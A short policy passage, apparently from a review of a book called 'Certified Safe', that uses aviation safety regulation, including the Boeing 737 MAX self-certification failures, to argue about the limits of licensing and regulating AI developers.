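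Aviation's safety record is encouraging, but its regulation has also failed. *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The record remains strong despite a collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. The Boeing 737 MAX is more worrying. The FAA had let Boeing do much of the certification work itself, and two crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers' expertise even more, and it might not get the chance to withdraw a system after a global catastrophe.

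A licence would not give people the choice that informed consent does. They would be more like people who live under a flight path, who never agreed to each aircraft overhead and depend on an authority that can ground unsafe ones.
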